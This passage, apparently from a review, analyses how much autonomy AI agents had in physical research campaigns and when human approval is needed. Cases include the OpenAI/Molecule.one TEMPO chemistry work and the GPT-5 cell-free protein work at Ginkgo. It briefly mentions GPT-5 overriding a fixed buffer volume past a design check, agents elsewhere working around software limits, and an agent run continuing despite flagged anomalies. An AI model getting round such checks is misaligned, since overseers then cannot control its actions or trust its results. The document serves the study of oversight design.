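A saved rule may also need judgement each time it applies. The 0.5 eV limit, which removed eight results, exists because a very large shift usually means that the surface has rearranged itself. A later series of calculations included a shift of −0.65 eV, which the limit would also reject, yet the researchers cite it in support of one of their final claims. They may have had a good reason to keep it, but they could not have got that reason from the rule alone. Even more of the work would recur in a physical laboratory, because someone has to clean up every spill, whereas a saved skill can prevent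 a software fault from happening again.

Counting interventions also gives a trivial approval the same weight as a decisive one. In one of the nine fork decisions, a person accepted 29 of the 50 main calculations even though they had missed the strict convergence test. In another, after an auditing agent noticed that the draft's central claim rested on an unfair comparison, a person moved computing time to a new series of calculations, which overturned the claim. People intervened only once for every 855 tool calls, but they chose which proposal to pursue, which results to accept and which claims to publish. The count of 16 interventions also excludes the experts' earlier work on the agents' skills and their later check of the manuscript's main claims.

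### Hours without a message and the share of experiments proposed

The time a laboratory runs without human input is easy to measure, but it depends heavily on how slow the equipment is. A furnace on a 21-hour programme can run all day without human input, even though the run involves no decisions. The Toronto LC-MS agent went more than eight hours without a message from the researcher, who had already asked it to analyse every well.

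The share of experiments an agent proposed can be a misleading measure of autonomy. At A-Lab GPSS, agents proposed 263 of 352 samples, or 75%, but a person sealed every sample that went for X-ray diffraction. The share would have been higher without the researchers' 77 starting samples, but the agents would have had less to work from. The share also does not account for choices people had already made. If chemists pick the reaction, the starting materials and the solvent, and software fills in thousands of combinations, the software has proposed nearly 100% of the experiments.

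A better record would list each decision, who made it and what it changed, along with the hours people spent at the bench. No one has published all of that for any campaign in this field, but OpenAI and its partners have published enough about two campaigns to reconstruct much of it.

### OpenAI and Molecule.one

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project with Molecule.one, a company that runs an automated chemistry laboratory. GPT-5.4 proposed the research. Molecule.one's agent, Maria, turned the chosen proposals into laboratory instructions, ran the experiments and returned the results. The project ran from the first prompt on 4 March to 4 June, when the team sent its findings to outside chemists.

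The reaction was Chan-Lam coupling, which uses copper to join a carbon-based fragment from a boronic acid to a nitrogen atom. Here the nitrogen came from primary sulfonamides, which are common in medicines but usually give low yields in this reaction. Each reaction cycle leaves the copper in a spent form, and an oxidant, normally oxygen from the air, restores it. Oxidants can also destroy the boronic acid before it reacts, so a stronger oxidant may lower the yield.

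#### How the proposal took shape

The team set a broad goal. Jastrzebski, who led the project at Molecule.one, says in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that they asked GPT-5.4 for a better Chan-Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing, without giving it a list of additives to choose from. Chemists wrote prompts asking whether some general strategy could improve the reaction, and the model generated and ranked thousands of proposals.

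OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* is an edited summary of how one of those proposals developed, not the model's original output. It marks where chemists stepped in.

In the first phase, GPT-5.4 began with environmentally friendly solvents, moved to boric acid as a promoter and then settled on primary sulfonamides. It ended the phase with a plan to test boric acid and fluoride, with no added oxidant. Chemists reviewed the highest-ranked proposals and asked the model to keep the starting materials but explore other reaction conditions.

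In the second phase, GPT-5.4 considered copper salts, molecules that bind to copper, and oxidants, including TEMPO, a mild and unusually stable radical. The model included TEMPO in several drafts as an uncertain probe of how the reaction works, then left it out of the phase's final plan, which favoured two other mild oxidants, NMO and benzoquinone. Chemists reviewed the proposals again and asked the model to keep the structure and refine the details. TEMPO returned in the third phase, after the model had dropped hydrogen peroxide and another strong oxidant as impractical.

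The chemists never suggested TEMPO, but their first steering prompt directed GPT-5.4 towards the set of conditions where it found TEMPO. The team did not report a run without steering, so it is unknown whether the model would have found TEMPO on its own.

The experiments also differed considerably from the last plan in OpenAI's summary.

| | Plan | First screen as run |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of starting materials | 500 | 96 |
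| Main solvents | DMSO and water | DMA, often with dioxane or diglyme |
| Copper used with TEMPO, relative to sulfonamide | 1% | 10% to 40% |
| TEMPO, relative to sulfonamide | 20% (from the preceding draft) | 100% |

Chemists ruled out DMSO because they feared it would react with the stronger oxidants. OpenAI calls this the largest human correction and describes the others as slight. It says that Maria generated the experimental grids, so Maria may have made the remaining changes, but who made them is unclear from the published accounts. The answer affects who deserves credit, because the benefit of TEMPO grew with the dose.

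#### What 10,080 reactions found

Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues report two screens in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*. Each combined 12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids, giving 96 pairs. The first screen tested every pair under 53 sets of conditions and the second under 52, for a total of (53 + 52) × 96 = 10,080 reactions. OpenAI says this is more than a chemist running three reactions every day would complete in a decade. At that rate, the reactions would take 9.2 years, or more than a decade if the chemist didn't work weekends.

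The first screen tested ten oxidants. Benzoquinone, one of the model's top two choices, reduced the yield, and NMO made little difference. Only TEMPO clearly helped. GPT-5.4 analysed these results and proposed a second screen, which varied the amounts of TEMPO and copper and tested some cheaper related compounds. One of them, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked about as well as TEMPO.

The headline figures come from the second screen. They compare the best conditions, which used two molecules of TEMPO per molecule of sulfonamide, to the same conditions without TEMPO.

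| | Without TEMPO | With TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated yield | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Pairs with a yield above 30% | 15 of 96 (15.6%) | 36 of 96 (37.5%) |
| Average yield of the side reaction that destroys boronic acid | 37.3% | 30.2% |

OpenAI's account and the chemists' preprint match on the first two rows. OpenAI also reports that yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids (7 of 8) and 83% of the sulfonamides (10 of 12). Rzymkowski and colleagues name only one sulfonamide that did slightly worse, which would mean that 11 of 12 improved.

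The improvement is probably real, because it rose with the dose of TEMPO at most copper levels, and a lucky result in a few wells would not produce that pattern. Its exact size is less certain, because the team picked the best of 52 sets of conditions and measured the gain on the same data, which tends to overstate it. The yields are also estimates, since they rely on software predictions of how strongly each product absorbs light, not on measurements of pure samples. An error in that prediction would affect a given product's yields equally with and without TEMPO, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the yields.

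Jastrzebski attributes the discovery to the number of experiments. He thinks that with fewer, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed it. The reasoning summary supports this, since the model's preferred oxidants failed and TEMPO, which it had rated less promising, worked. The laboratory ran 10,080 reactions, but their results shaped the choice of experiments only once, between the two screens.

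#### The repeats at the bench

Chemists then repeated 14 pairs by hand, using more than 500 times as much material. TEMPO gave more product in 11 of the 14 and more than doubled it in eight. The measurements in the preprint's tables match both of OpenAI's figures.

The 14 pairs combine two tests, however. The chemists chose the first four because they had done well with TEMPO in the first screen, and ran them with the recipe from that screen. Three of the four improved. The other ten used the final recipe, and nine of their ten boronic acids were new to the project, so they are the fairer test of whether the result carries over to other molecules. Eight of the ten improved. In the worst case, TEMPO cut the amount of product by about three-quarters.

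The team that ran the screens also ran these repeats. Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint and supported its claim to novelty, but they did not repeat the reactions. One of the original studies of Chan-Lam coupling had already tried TEMPO on a few examples, so the new part is its broad testing and its use with primary sulfonamides.

#### What "near-autonomous" covers

Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, explained who did what in an interview with Buntz (2026) for *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. Combined with OpenAI's account and the reasoning summary, his explanation gives a fairly full list.

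| Stage | What people did | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chose the type of reaction and wrote the prompts, including those for grading proposals | Narrowed the topic to primary sulfonamides |
| After the first phase | Picked proposals to continue and asked for other reaction conditions | Explored copper salts, copper-binding molecules and oxidants |
| After the second phase | Picked again and asked for refinements | Revised the list of oxidants |
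| Choice of projects | Selected four proposals from a short list | Generated and ranked thousands |
| Experimental plan | Ruled out DMSO, made smaller corrections and gave the final go-ahead | Wrote the detailed instructions |
| Laboratory work | Prepared reagents and consumables and helped with basic operations | Ran and analysed the reactions |
| Second screen | Gave the final go-ahead | Reanalysed the data and proposed the experiments |
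| Validation | Chose 14 pairs and repeated them by hand | |
| Publication | Searched the literature for earlier work and wrote the manuscript | |

OpenAI cites these human decisions as its reason for writing "near-autonomous" instead of "fully autonomous", and says the work does not show that AI can run a chemistry research programme from end to end. The label is fair for the ideas and the thousands of individual reactions, but it fits project selection and validation poorly because people controlled both.

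According to OpenAI, experiments supported three of the four chosen proposals and disproved one. Because all four had passed both the model's ranking and the chemists' review, this success rate does not measure the model's performance alone. Nobody tested the thousands of proposals that people never saw, or the short-listed ones they turned down, so it is unknown how much the chemists' judgement contributed to the three successes.

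### OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks

Two other OpenAI projects are in biology and are included here to show how people and software divided the work. The larger one used GPT-5 to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients instead of in living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports six rounds of experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks, which has a robotic laboratory in Boston. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, and the cost per gram of a fluorescent test protein fell by 40%.

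In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report figures for the six rounds that add up to 480 plates and 28,008 mixtures, although they state the total for the rounds as 29,527. They give those larger totals for the whole project and do not explain the difference.

#### Checks on each design

GPT-5 described each plate in a structured file, and software checked the layout, controls, number of repeats, available reagents and permitted volumes. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 write twice as many as were needed. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that ran the machines, so GPT-5 chose only what went into the wells.

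The researchers found serious design errors in two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed buffer volume to make room for more reagents, so the wells received too much liquid. In the other, it had divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, and the wells contained only glucose and ribose. Both plates had passed the check, which the team tightened after the first error.

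Smith and colleagues conclude that such errors affected less than 1% of executed designs. That figure reflects GPT-5 and the check together, because designs that the check rejected were never executed. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* also describes a design, apparently the first of the two, that contained a negative volume of water. According to the article, technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiment anyway, at a slightly larger volume. If so, people made a decision during the campaign that would not be included in a count based on the published paper.

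#### The work around the robots

People changed the experimental materials during Smith and colleagues' campaign, although the paper says that human intervention was mainly limited to preparing, loading and unloading reagents and consumables. In the first round, repeats of the same mixture varied by more than 40% on some plates, which GPT-5 criticised in its notes. People diluted several stock solutions so that the robot could dispense them more accurately, replaced an ingredient to reduce clumping, and tested the changes by hand. The typical variation fell to 17%. People also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and, after the third round, switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract.

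In the fourth round, researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools, more detailed data and the paper that reported the existing cost record. Performance then jumped, but the DNA and extract had also improved, so nobody can say how much of the jump came from GPT-5's new tools.

The 40% saving also depends partly on amounts that GPT-5 did not choose. The robots added fixed amounts of extract and DNA to every test well. Extract made up 25% of the mixture, down from 30% in the earlier record, and the DNA was about 40% less concentrated. The published prices and yields allow a rough breakdown of the saving, assuming the reported reagent cost is for the cheapest mixture.

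| | Earlier record | Cheapest new mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Extract and DNA, per litre | about $1,530 | about $1,200 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | about $140 | about $80 |
| Protein made, per litre | 2.39 g | 3.04 g |
| Total cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

More than four-fifths of the saving per litre therefore came from using less extract and DNA. GPT-5 still deserves some credit, because its mixtures had to make plenty of protein with less of both. The team could have separated the contributions by running the earlier record's mixture with the new extract and DNA, but it used the published values for that mixture.

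People also prepared the mixtures for the final comparison by hand, in small tubes that let in more oxygen than the robot's 384-well plates. In the plates, the cheapest mixture made 0.29 grams of protein per litre, about a tenth as much as in the tubes.

### A campaign without steering

In the other biological project, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 tried to improve a method for copying DNA into bacteria. Scientists carried out its experiments and uploaded the data, but the prompts stayed the same throughout and nobody advised the model beyond answering questions about the procedure. GPT-5 found a new approach, but it kept exploring new ideas when it could have been refining the best one. OpenAI attributes this to the fixed prompts and thinks a better balance would have brought larger gains.

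In the TEMPO project, chemists provided that balance with two short requests, first to fix the starting materials and then to fix the structure of the plan. The comparison is only suggestive because the two projects used different models on different problems. A more direct test would be to give the same model the same problem with and without such requests.

### Who did what in the main campaigns

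The next table covers physical campaigns reported in enough detail to compare the division of work. It leaves out MatHarness, which handled no samples.

| Campaign | Set the goal | Chose experiments | Prepared samples | Repaired faults | Verified results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, 2023 | Researchers | Recipe models and a search algorithm | Robots | People, sometimes remotely | Software, then researchers and outside critics |
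| A-Lab GPSS | Researchers | Agents for 263 samples, researchers for 89 | Robots; people sealed samples for X-ray diffraction | People corrected a misread conductivity value | Researchers rechecked X-ray patterns |
| Toronto LC-MS | Researcher | Agent, after chemists reviewed the screen | People | Researcher requested repeats of two failed wells | Three chemists and a reference sample |
| La Agente Óptima, droplets | User | Optimiser, with the last experiment chosen by the agent | Automated equipment | A person found the shifted light; the agent corrected its handling of failures | The agent reviewed the data and advised repeats |
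| OpenAI and Molecule.one | Chemists | GPT-5.4 and Maria, with chemists selecting and correcting plans | Robots, with stocks and other help from people | Chemists corrected plans | Chemists repeated 14 pairs |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Researchers | GPT-5, within fixed protocols | Robots, with stocks and extract from people | Staff changed stocks and tightened the design check | Robots ran controls; people retested the best mixtures |

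Software now does most of the choosing, and robots do much of the preparation. People set the goal in all six campaigns, dealt with most of the faults, and did at least part of the verification in five. The entries under "Repaired faults" are probably the least complete because so few fault logs have been published.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep some of this information private. Ginkgo and OpenAI released the software that checked GPT-5's designs and described both faulty plates. Molecule.one published its protocols and tables of conditions, but Byrski told Buntz that the company had no plans to release the raw data from the screens. The supplement to *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* omits the method for estimating yields, which the company considers confidential but may share privately on request. Outside chemists can therefore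 repeat the reactions but cannot recalculate the average yields.

Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, two American start-ups building AI-run laboratories, have mainly publicised their funding, facilities and ambitions. To place either company in the table, an outsider would need an account of a specific campaign that shows what the staff did and what the software did.

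## Where human approval is needed

People set the goal in all six physical campaigns in the last table, but how often they approved later steps varied widely. In Toronto, a researcher approved one set of campaign limits, and the agent then chose its own measurements. In the Molecule.one project, chemists gave final approval for each screen. Researchers disagree about which arrangement is right. Some would approve the limits once, some would bring in a person at a few decisive points, and some would require approval in every cycle.

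### The three positions

#### Approve the limits once

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* argues that laboratories should achieve autonomy "by defining where an agent may act". Once a person has approved the limits and switched on execution, the agent works without sign-off for each measurement, and people step in only for exceptional decisions. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a similar rule for InternLab, a design for a network of laboratories. Software checks that each action is authorised before it reaches the equipment. If an action fails a check, the software can refuse it, scale it back, ask for new authorisation or hand it to a person.

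This position holds only if people can write down in advance what would make an action unacceptable, software enforces those limits, and mistakes within them do little harm. The strongest objection is that a harmful or misleading experiment can fall within the limits, because a list of permitted wells and methods contains no information about chemistry. The Toronto campaign could not test this, since the agent only measured samples that people had already prepared. The team also has not tested a campaign in which a warning sign pauses the work until a person decides whether to continue. Enforcement was also incomplete, because the researcher's budget change bypassed the approval step. Agents in other settings have worked around software limits, so testing checks only against honest mistakes does not show that they would stop an agent that tries to get around them.

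Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Varinia Bernales, senior authors on the Toronto paper, also published a 2026 commentary in *Chem* on building "trust infrastructure" for agents that run experiments, which its title contrasts with "fragile eloquence". The Toronto design is consistent with this idea because its checks apply in the same way however convincingly the agent explains a request. The case for approving limits once therefore depends more on the quality of the checks than on trust in the model.

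#### Involve a person at decisive points

Christoph Scheurer and Karsten Reuter, who study catalysis at the Fritz Haber Institute in Berlin, want people to keep control inside the loop. The institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025) summarises their argument that a person must question the framework and redefine the scientific question, because an AI system can find the best experiment within a given framework but cannot yet do either. They also want AI systems that keep working reliably when people change the loop partway through. Such supervision should take little time in catalysis, where campaigns have few rounds because researchers must watch a catalyst degrade over long periods.

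Human approval also makes sense when a new hazard arises. Leong, Griesbach and colleagues (2024), in *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, call for safeguards as these laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry, because accidents could range from near-misses to catastrophic failures. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, would leave large-scale exploration and execution to AI and keep people central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability, a role that covers both the goal and the final claim.

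All this assumes that there are few decisive points and that someone can recognise them in advance. Two examples already weaken part of Scheurer and Reuter's premise. La Agente Óptima replaced its own search space after finding that most of the candidates could not be built, and GPT-5.4 narrowed a broad goal to one class of molecules. In both cases, people still decided whether the problem was worth solving.

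The more serious objection is that an important error can occur during routine work. At A-Lab GPSS, a misread conductivity value entered the records in the middle of the campaign and led an agent to a false theory. A person who checked only when a goal was set, a new hazard arose or a claim was published would have missed it.

#### Require sign-off in every cycle

Tobias and Wahab want people who understand an experiment to be accountable for its safety and to "review and approve all experimental plans and executable code". A closed loop produces a new plan in each cycle, so this would require approval in every cycle, although they do not say so explicitly. They would also lock the plans and code after approval. To make review easier, they ask developers to provide symbols and short plain-language summaries.

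Advocates of human sign-off argue that AI is not yet trustworthy enough to be in charge of safety. No legal system holds a machine liable for damage, so the threat of liability works only if a person remains responsible. They also fear that one highly publicised accident could obstruct the whole field. But sign-off can prevent accidents only if the reviewer notices what is wrong.

The strongest objection to requiring human approval is the volume of work. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper, argues that scientific output is already outgrowing people's ability to check it and that agents will make this much worse. During the Toronto agent's longest stretch without a message from the researcher, a reviewer would have had to approve a request about every 39 minutes, each for a routine measurement of a finished sample. The reviewer might start approving requests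 without reading them, which would leave the laboratory with an accountable person but no check on the agent's requests.

### What a reviewer can see in a plan

A person who signs off every cycle or approves a new hazard has to judge the experiment from its description. Only some of the faults from earlier campaigns and examples would have been visible in a written plan.

| Fault | Could a reviewer see it in the plan? |
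|---|---|
| A plate whose wells contain only glucose and ribose | Yes, from the list of volumes |
| Hydrochloric acid poured into bleach | Yes, if the plan names both substances |
| Barium carbonate reacting with a platinum crucible | Perhaps, although a chemist wrote that recipe |
| A stock solution ten times weaker than its record | No, because the plan repeats the wrong figure |
| Concentrated dye left inside pipette tips | No, because it appears only when the robot mixes the liquid |

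Reviewers can help catch errors of reasoning. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) lists typical chemical mistakes of AI systems, including invented reactivity, unbalanced reactions and errors about the three-dimensional shape of molecules, all of which a chemist can find on paper. Sensors and control samples are needed to detect physical faults such as a bubble or a mislabelled bottle, because these don't show up in the plan.

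Predicting whether an experiment will work is harder than judging whether it is safe and coherent. In Bassen and colleagues' study, only 17% of attempts to make unreported compounds with the chemist's own recipes succeeded. A reviewer who rejected every recipe that seemed likely to fail would leave little to test, and might also reject some that would unexpectedly have worked. It makes more sense to ask reviewers whether a plan is dangerous, incoherent or unable to answer its research question than whether it will succeed.

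Campaign reports give little idea of how accurate reviewers are, partly because laboratories rarely run the plans that reviewers reject. For example, chemists on the Molecule.one project may well have been right to rule out the solvent DMSO, but nobody ran the plan with DMSO. A laboratory could measure its reviewers' accuracy by planting faults in some sound plans, then counting how many faults the reviewers catch and how many unaltered plans they reject.

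### When nearly every request is sound

Suppose that one request in 200 is bad. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.5% of the time, and for long periods the approval record will look the same as a careful reviewer's. Whether careful review is worth the time depends on what it prevents:

share of requests that are bad × chance of catching a bad one × loss avoided > time spent on each request

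If one request in 200 is bad and a two-minute review catches 80% of the bad ones, reviewing saves time only when a bad request would waste more than 2 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8) = 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. Reviewing a 21-hour furnace run would therefore be worthwhile, but reviewing a 15-minute injection would not. If boredom lowers the catch rate to 20%, the threshold rises to about 33 hours, and even the furnace run no longer justifies a review. These figures are illustrative and omit the losses from refusing good experiments. They also measure all harm in hours, which is not a suitable way to value an injury.

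There are good reasons to expect the people approving experiments to become less attentive. Leonel da Silva and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves operators to watch for rare, serious failures while they lose the skills needed to deal with them. They also cite research showing that people tend to trust a machine's recommendation too much, even when human judgement might be better. Their argument is about laboratories in general, and they did not measure how carefully anyone approved experiments.

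Survey data in the same paper, however, suggest that researchers' attitudes toward AI are not becoming complacent. In Wiley's surveys, the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share worried about AI inventing facts rose from 51% to 64%. But researchers who worry about AI can still approve a request without reading it after seeing many identical ones.

Bainbridge's observation is a problem for all three positions. People who approve limits once, or who step in only at decisive points, may be out of practice when something goes wrong. People who sign off every cycle often practise approving plans, but not necessarily running experiments. Occasional drills with planted faults would help in either case, and doing some experiments by hand would maintain practical skills.

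### What an error costs

The time threshold depends on the potential loss. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* notes that an agent's wrong decision can waste hours of robotic synthesis or create hazardous conditions. A wasted sample can usually be remade. A damaged instrument may be repairable, but everyone who shares it has to wait, and an injury may be permanent.

The same action can also have worse consequences at one facility than at another. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* treats full autonomy as a goal for laboratories that own their equipment, but as an unacceptable operational risk at national facilities with many users. Failures at national facilities are expensive, and the experiments vary too much for one set of limits to suit them all. The paper therefore favours supervised autonomy there.

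The next cycle may contradict a bad measurement, but the loop cannot correct a false publication. Although the publication causes no physical harm, its claim stays in the literature until someone challenges it. A-Lab's correction took almost 26 months.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) explains why the final claim needs a separate check. A successful run in a self-driving laboratory supports the claim that the workflow made or optimised its targets under stated criteria. It does not by itself show that a material is new, reveal a general mechanism or establish that the material is ready for use. Those claims need evidence from outside the loop, such as a search for earlier reports. Someone therefore has to compare the wording of the claim with the evidence, even if every machine worked perfectly.

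### Three requests, three kinds of approval

*Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that human oversight should match the role a language model plays. In a laboratory, matching oversight to the action is more practical, because one agent might request all three of the following actions in a week.

| | Another measurement of an existing sample | A new reaction at microlitre scale | A scale-up |
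|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reviewer judge it from the plan? | Mostly | Hazards often, results seldom | Only with data on heat and gas |
| Could approval become routine? | Very easily | Yes, in a large screen | Less easily, because requests are few |
| What might an error cost? | Instrument time | Usually a sample | Equipment or an injury |
| When should a person approve? | Once per campaign | Once for an assessed set of reagents, and again for a new hazard | Every time |

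#### Another measurement

One approval is enough for most repeat measurements. If an agent measures the wrong well in Toronto, it loses about 15 minutes and can measure the right one next. A person should separately approve any measurement that would use up an irreplaceable sample or whose new settings could damage the instrument. Software can recognise both cases if someone has recorded how much sample remains and which settings are safe.

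#### A new reaction at microlitre scale

Tobias and Wahab point out that small amounts of material limit the severity of most accidents. A well in the Toronto screen held 2 µmol of starting material. If each molecule released one molecule of gas, the well would give off about 0.05 mL, whereas one mole of starting material would give off about 24 litres.

However, a few substances are dangerous even in tiny amounts, and a bottle of stock solution holds far more than a well. Waste is also a risk, because acid and bleach may be harmless in separate wells but release chlorine if a robot empties both into one container. Tobias and Wahab therefore want reviewers to consider how materials are handled, mixed and disposed of throughout a project, as well as the reaction itself.

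Chemists could assess a set of reagents, amounts and temperatures once, including the waste they produce, and let the agent combine them freely. The agent would need new approval for anything outside that set. In the Toronto team's planned next step, an operator who mixes the reagents would have a chance to object. If a machine mixes them instead, the laboratory loses this informal check and needs to replace it with a chemical check that it has tested.

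#### A scale-up

A reaction that is safe in a well can overheat in a flask. Scaling up from 0.2 mL to 200 mL in a vessel of the same shape multiplies the volume, and therefore the heat released, by 1,000. The surface through which heat escapes grows only 100 times, so each millilitre has a tenth as much surface to cool it. A successful microlitre experiment is weak evidence that the larger reaction will be safe, because the small well may have lost heat almost as fast as the reaction produced it.

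A person should therefore approve every scale-up, and should have measurements of heat and gas as well as the recipe. Reviewer fatigue is less of a problem here, since a campaign of thousands of small reactions may lead to only a few larger ones. If the laboratory wants to leave a scale-up unattended, it needs more than approval of the chemistry. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* calls for a formal safety case (a documented argument that the operation is safe), documented limits, and clear responsibility for human override.

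### AutoResearchClaw's seven modes

The most direct comparison of different amounts of oversight comes from computational research. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that takes a machine-learning topic through 23 stages, from the idea to a finished paper. The researchers ran it on ten topics in seven modes, which differed in where the agents received guidance. All the experiments were programs and involved no samples or instruments.

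A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The published acceptance rates exclude runs that produced no valid paper, so the last column gives the number accepted out of all ten topics.

| Mode | Stages with guidance | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 3: literature, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
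| Pre-Experiment | 3: literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3: analysis of results, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | 6: those of Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | 8: the boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted guidance consistently beats both full autonomy and approval at every step. CoPilot, the targeted-guidance mode, produced the best papers by a wide margin. Its acceptance rate was 87.5%, compared with 50% for Step-by-Step, but that lead looks less decisive when every topic is counted, because CoPilot had papers accepted on seven topics and Step-by-Step on five.

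Targeted guidance helped on one topic that required the agents to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data. In Full-Auto mode, all eight methods gave identical results with zero error. Software flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The results also passed the check for invented numbers, because the zeros were real outputs. In CoPilot mode, the agents received guidance to make sure that the methods gave different results, and the final paper contained a meaningful comparison. The equivalent in a wet lab would be a plate on which every well gives the same reading, which someone should question before anyone writes up the experiment.

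It is less clear why Step-by-Step did worse than CoPilot, since it covered all six of CoPilot's stages. Liu and colleagues say that each mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, and that approvals at unimportant stages added noise. But an approval with no content should not make a paper worse. They also describe Step-by-Step as mostly approvals, so it may have received less useful advice. The number of interventions is also uncertain, because the results table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot allowed extra pauses when the system was uncertain, which may explain part of the difference.

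Chance is another possible explanation, because each mode had only one run per topic in this comparison. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran Full-Auto three times on each topic and kept the best result, which raised its mean quality to 5.62 without any guidance. That is higher than Step-by-Step's single-run average, so luck in a single run can matter as much as some kinds of oversight. For the cross-validation topic, the scores came from the system's own quality check, a stage at which CoPilot also received guidance, so the guidance may have influenced the score as well as the paper.

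The study could not test whether approval becomes routine, because its interventions were scripted rather than made by people who could tire. One of the system's features, SmartPause, could make routine approval worse. It learns from past decisions when to request approval, and does so less often at stages where the person nearly always approves. This saves time if the person approves because the work is good, but it also reduces the number of requests if the person has stopped reading them.

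These results also apply only partly to a chemistry laboratory, where errors can do more harm. Each run cost about $3 to $15 in language-model fees, and a failed program could be rerun. The comparison supports putting human effort into designing experiments and interpreting results, but it offers no evidence about how often someone should approve the use of a hazardous reagent.

### The missing physical experiment

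To find out how much approval a physical loop needs, researchers would have to change only the approval rule and keep the laboratory, agent and task the same. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compares Bayesian optimisation with an agent on a simple colour-mixing task, and the Liverpool catalysis trial compared a language model with a team of chemists. Both studies compared ways of choosing experiments rather than approval rules, although the Liverpool trial found that only human inspection caught the model's reasoning errors.

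In a catalyst campaign described in *The convergent laboratory* (2026), scientists could inspect and edit the curves that a machine-learning model used to relate each catalyst's properties to its performance. This let them add what they knew about the chemistry. Robots made the metal alloy powders, and the equipment tested 30 catalysts in two hours. The team found a record-performing catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into propylene in five weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks of conventional work. That comparison combines the effects of the robots, the model and the scientists' edits. A second campaign with the same robots and an unedited model would show what the edits contributed.

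Researchers could start testing approval rules cheaply on the Toronto team's simulated instrument. They could plant faulty files among the archived measurements, then have real people supervise the same agent under each rule. They could record how many faults got through, how many sound requests people refused and how much time the supervision took. This would test whether people, as well as the agent, notice faults, without using any chemicals. Testing the approval of new reactions would still require a physical laboratory, and the planted faults would have to be harmless if someone missed them.
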